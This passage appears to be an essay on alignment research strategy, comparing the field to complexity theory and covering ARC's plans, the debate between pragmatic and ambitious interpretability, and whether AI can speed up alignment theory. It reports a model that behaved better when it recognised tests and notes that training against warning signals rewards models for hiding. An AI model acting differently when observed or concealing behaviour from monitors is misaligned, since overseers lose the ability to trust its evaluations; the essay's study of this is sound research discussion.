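In one online discussion, an alignment researcher compared the field with complexity theory. Many complexity theorists would love to settle P versus NP, but they find it slightly embarrassing to say they are working on it, because they have proofs that whole classes of argument cannot succeed. They work instead on related questions, such as the limits of restricted circuits, that they think someone must answer before or along with the main one. Similarly, the researcher said, many people had tried to think of a complete solution to alignment, found they weren't ready to write one down, and moved to problems they hoped involved the hard part. Another participant largely agreed, but thought alignment might be easier than P versus NP and that nobody had yet written a good account of the hard part of alignment.

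That reply points to the weakest part of the comparison. Complexity theorists have barrier results, but someone who sets aside the hard part of alignment usually has only the experience of having been stuck, which Wentworth's Carol also had.

ARC does have something like a barrier. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, no method that looks only at the finished network could explain it. ARC therefore plans to take a detour and watch the network during training, while the structure is still forming. Other researchers can check the reasoning behind this plan.

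Hubinger doubts that alignment is quite as hard as P versus NP and thinks the Apollo programme may be a better comparison. If so, progress would depend less on one missing idea and more on a lot of organised work, which newcomers can join before anyone has a complete theory.

### Measurable payoff or full understanding?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained models, argued publicly about the same choice in late 2025. A Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda had spent years trying to reverse-engineer networks, aiming for a complete account of the mechanism. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it was now choosing problems by their importance for safety and measuring progress with *proxy tasks*, objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal.

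Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) points out that this simple technique did better than more complex ones. The subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so 8 per cent may not be the true rate.

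The team had a more painful experience with sparse autoencoders, its main focus in 2024. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item means something to people. Researchers judged them by how closely the rewritten activity matched the original. The match improved, but nobody knew how good it had to be. The team learned more from trying a task, where it predicted that detectors built from these items would cope better with unfamiliar data, and mostly they didn't. Lehman and Stanley's robots failed because their score measured closeness to the goal. The team's score measured progress on an indirect approach, but nobody had checked that this approach led to the goal.

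Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time. He compares full understanding to using a debugger, which reveals many false assumptions at once. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

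In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this in models it trains specially to be easy to understand, which he admits complicates the comparison. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that he knows of.

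One commenter thought Gao's goal unattainable because a model contains too much detail for a person to hold in mind, and because answering even one question confidently requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another defended the goal, arguing that there is a limit to what pragmatic methods can achieve, since training a model against a warning signal rewards it for hiding whatever sets off the signal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that a team pursuing both understanding and a metric will end up pursuing the metric.

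The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Nanda's team accepts that some of the field should pursue basic science and says that the charge of preferring quick wins to breakthroughs "might be true". It thinks that researchers drift towards basic science because they enjoy it, so the next person should lean away from it. Gao's critic wants ambitious projects to continue because they may produce new tools. The two sides disagree about how many researchers should take each approach, as Kitcher's chemists would.

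### Excuses and missing tools

The best argument against detours in alignment is that they rarely fail visibly. A theory-builder can always say that the foundations need a few more years. Grothendieck could have said this, but by 1963 he had proved parts of the Weil conjectures, and other mathematicians could see that the theory was working. Alignment has no such intermediate conjectures that everyone accepts. To address this, Nanda's team recommends exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, then looking for a task on which the new insight helps, and extending the period only once. This rule would stop many people from wasting months, but it would also have stopped Grothendieck in 1955.

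Practical work can also be an excuse. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the field no longer aspires to solve misalignment and has given up without noticing. They argued that nobody can tell in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements, which might greatly reduce the risk.

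On the other hand, people who attack the hard part directly may find that they can't say what they are trying to prove. ARC wants to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. Winer thinks a method for doing this would solve both deception and cheating on tasks, but he says that nobody has turned the hope into a precise conjecture and that he cannot begin to explain how the method would work. ARC has mostly set this goal aside while it studies why models perform well.

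The more modest target seems to have helped. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman writes that ARC was progressing faster than at any time since he first worked there in 2022. He credits a new focus on beating random sampling, a more concrete goal than the earlier ones. This fits Atiyah's view that a student needs a definite problem to find out which theories are useful. However, ARC is judging its own progress here, and nobody yet knows whether beating sampling will make alignment easier.

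### Can AI systems shorten the detour?

If AI systems could do most of the research, a theory that would have taken 15 years might take one or two. By late 2026 they could prove some precisely stated open conjectures, but they had done much worse on open-ended questions. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and found no substantial progress on the questions. Two questions are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since. But theory-building depends heavily on open-ended research, which the agents did badly.

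The work that AI can't speed up limits how much time AI can save. Suppose a theory needs 15 years of work and AI can do two-thirds of it ten times as fast. That part then takes one year and the rest still takes five, for a total of six years. If AI can speed up only a third of the work, the total is ten and a half years.

ARC seems better placed than most to gain from automation. Many of its problems are precise, separate and easy to check, and it is hiring someone to automate as much of the research as possible. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that can be tested by experiment or checked formally, and thinks this automation could then help with the conceptual part. Agent foundations would gain less at first, because the hard part is largely finding the right definitions.

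The same systems also speed up the development of more powerful AI. That work often has a clear number to improve, which makes it easier to automate than most alignment research. AI could therefore bring AGI forward faster than it speeds up the theory. Even if it cuts the preparation from 15 years to six, the theory still comes too late if AGI moves from 12 years away to five.

Carlsmith proposes a different kind of detour: first build an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best people, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. He argues that such a system is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so this approach is feasible whenever the direct one is. Wentworth would see it as the most common way of avoiding the hard part. The proposal resembles a reduction, but Ribet proved that modularity would imply Fermat's theorem, whereas nobody has shown that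 a safe AI researcher would be enough to solve alignment.

Hubinger supports the plan but gives several reasons for people to keep working on the hard parts themselves. The research system has to be aligned too, and it may need more time than a race between developers allows. People who have never worked on the hard parts also won't know what to ask it for or be able to judge its answers.
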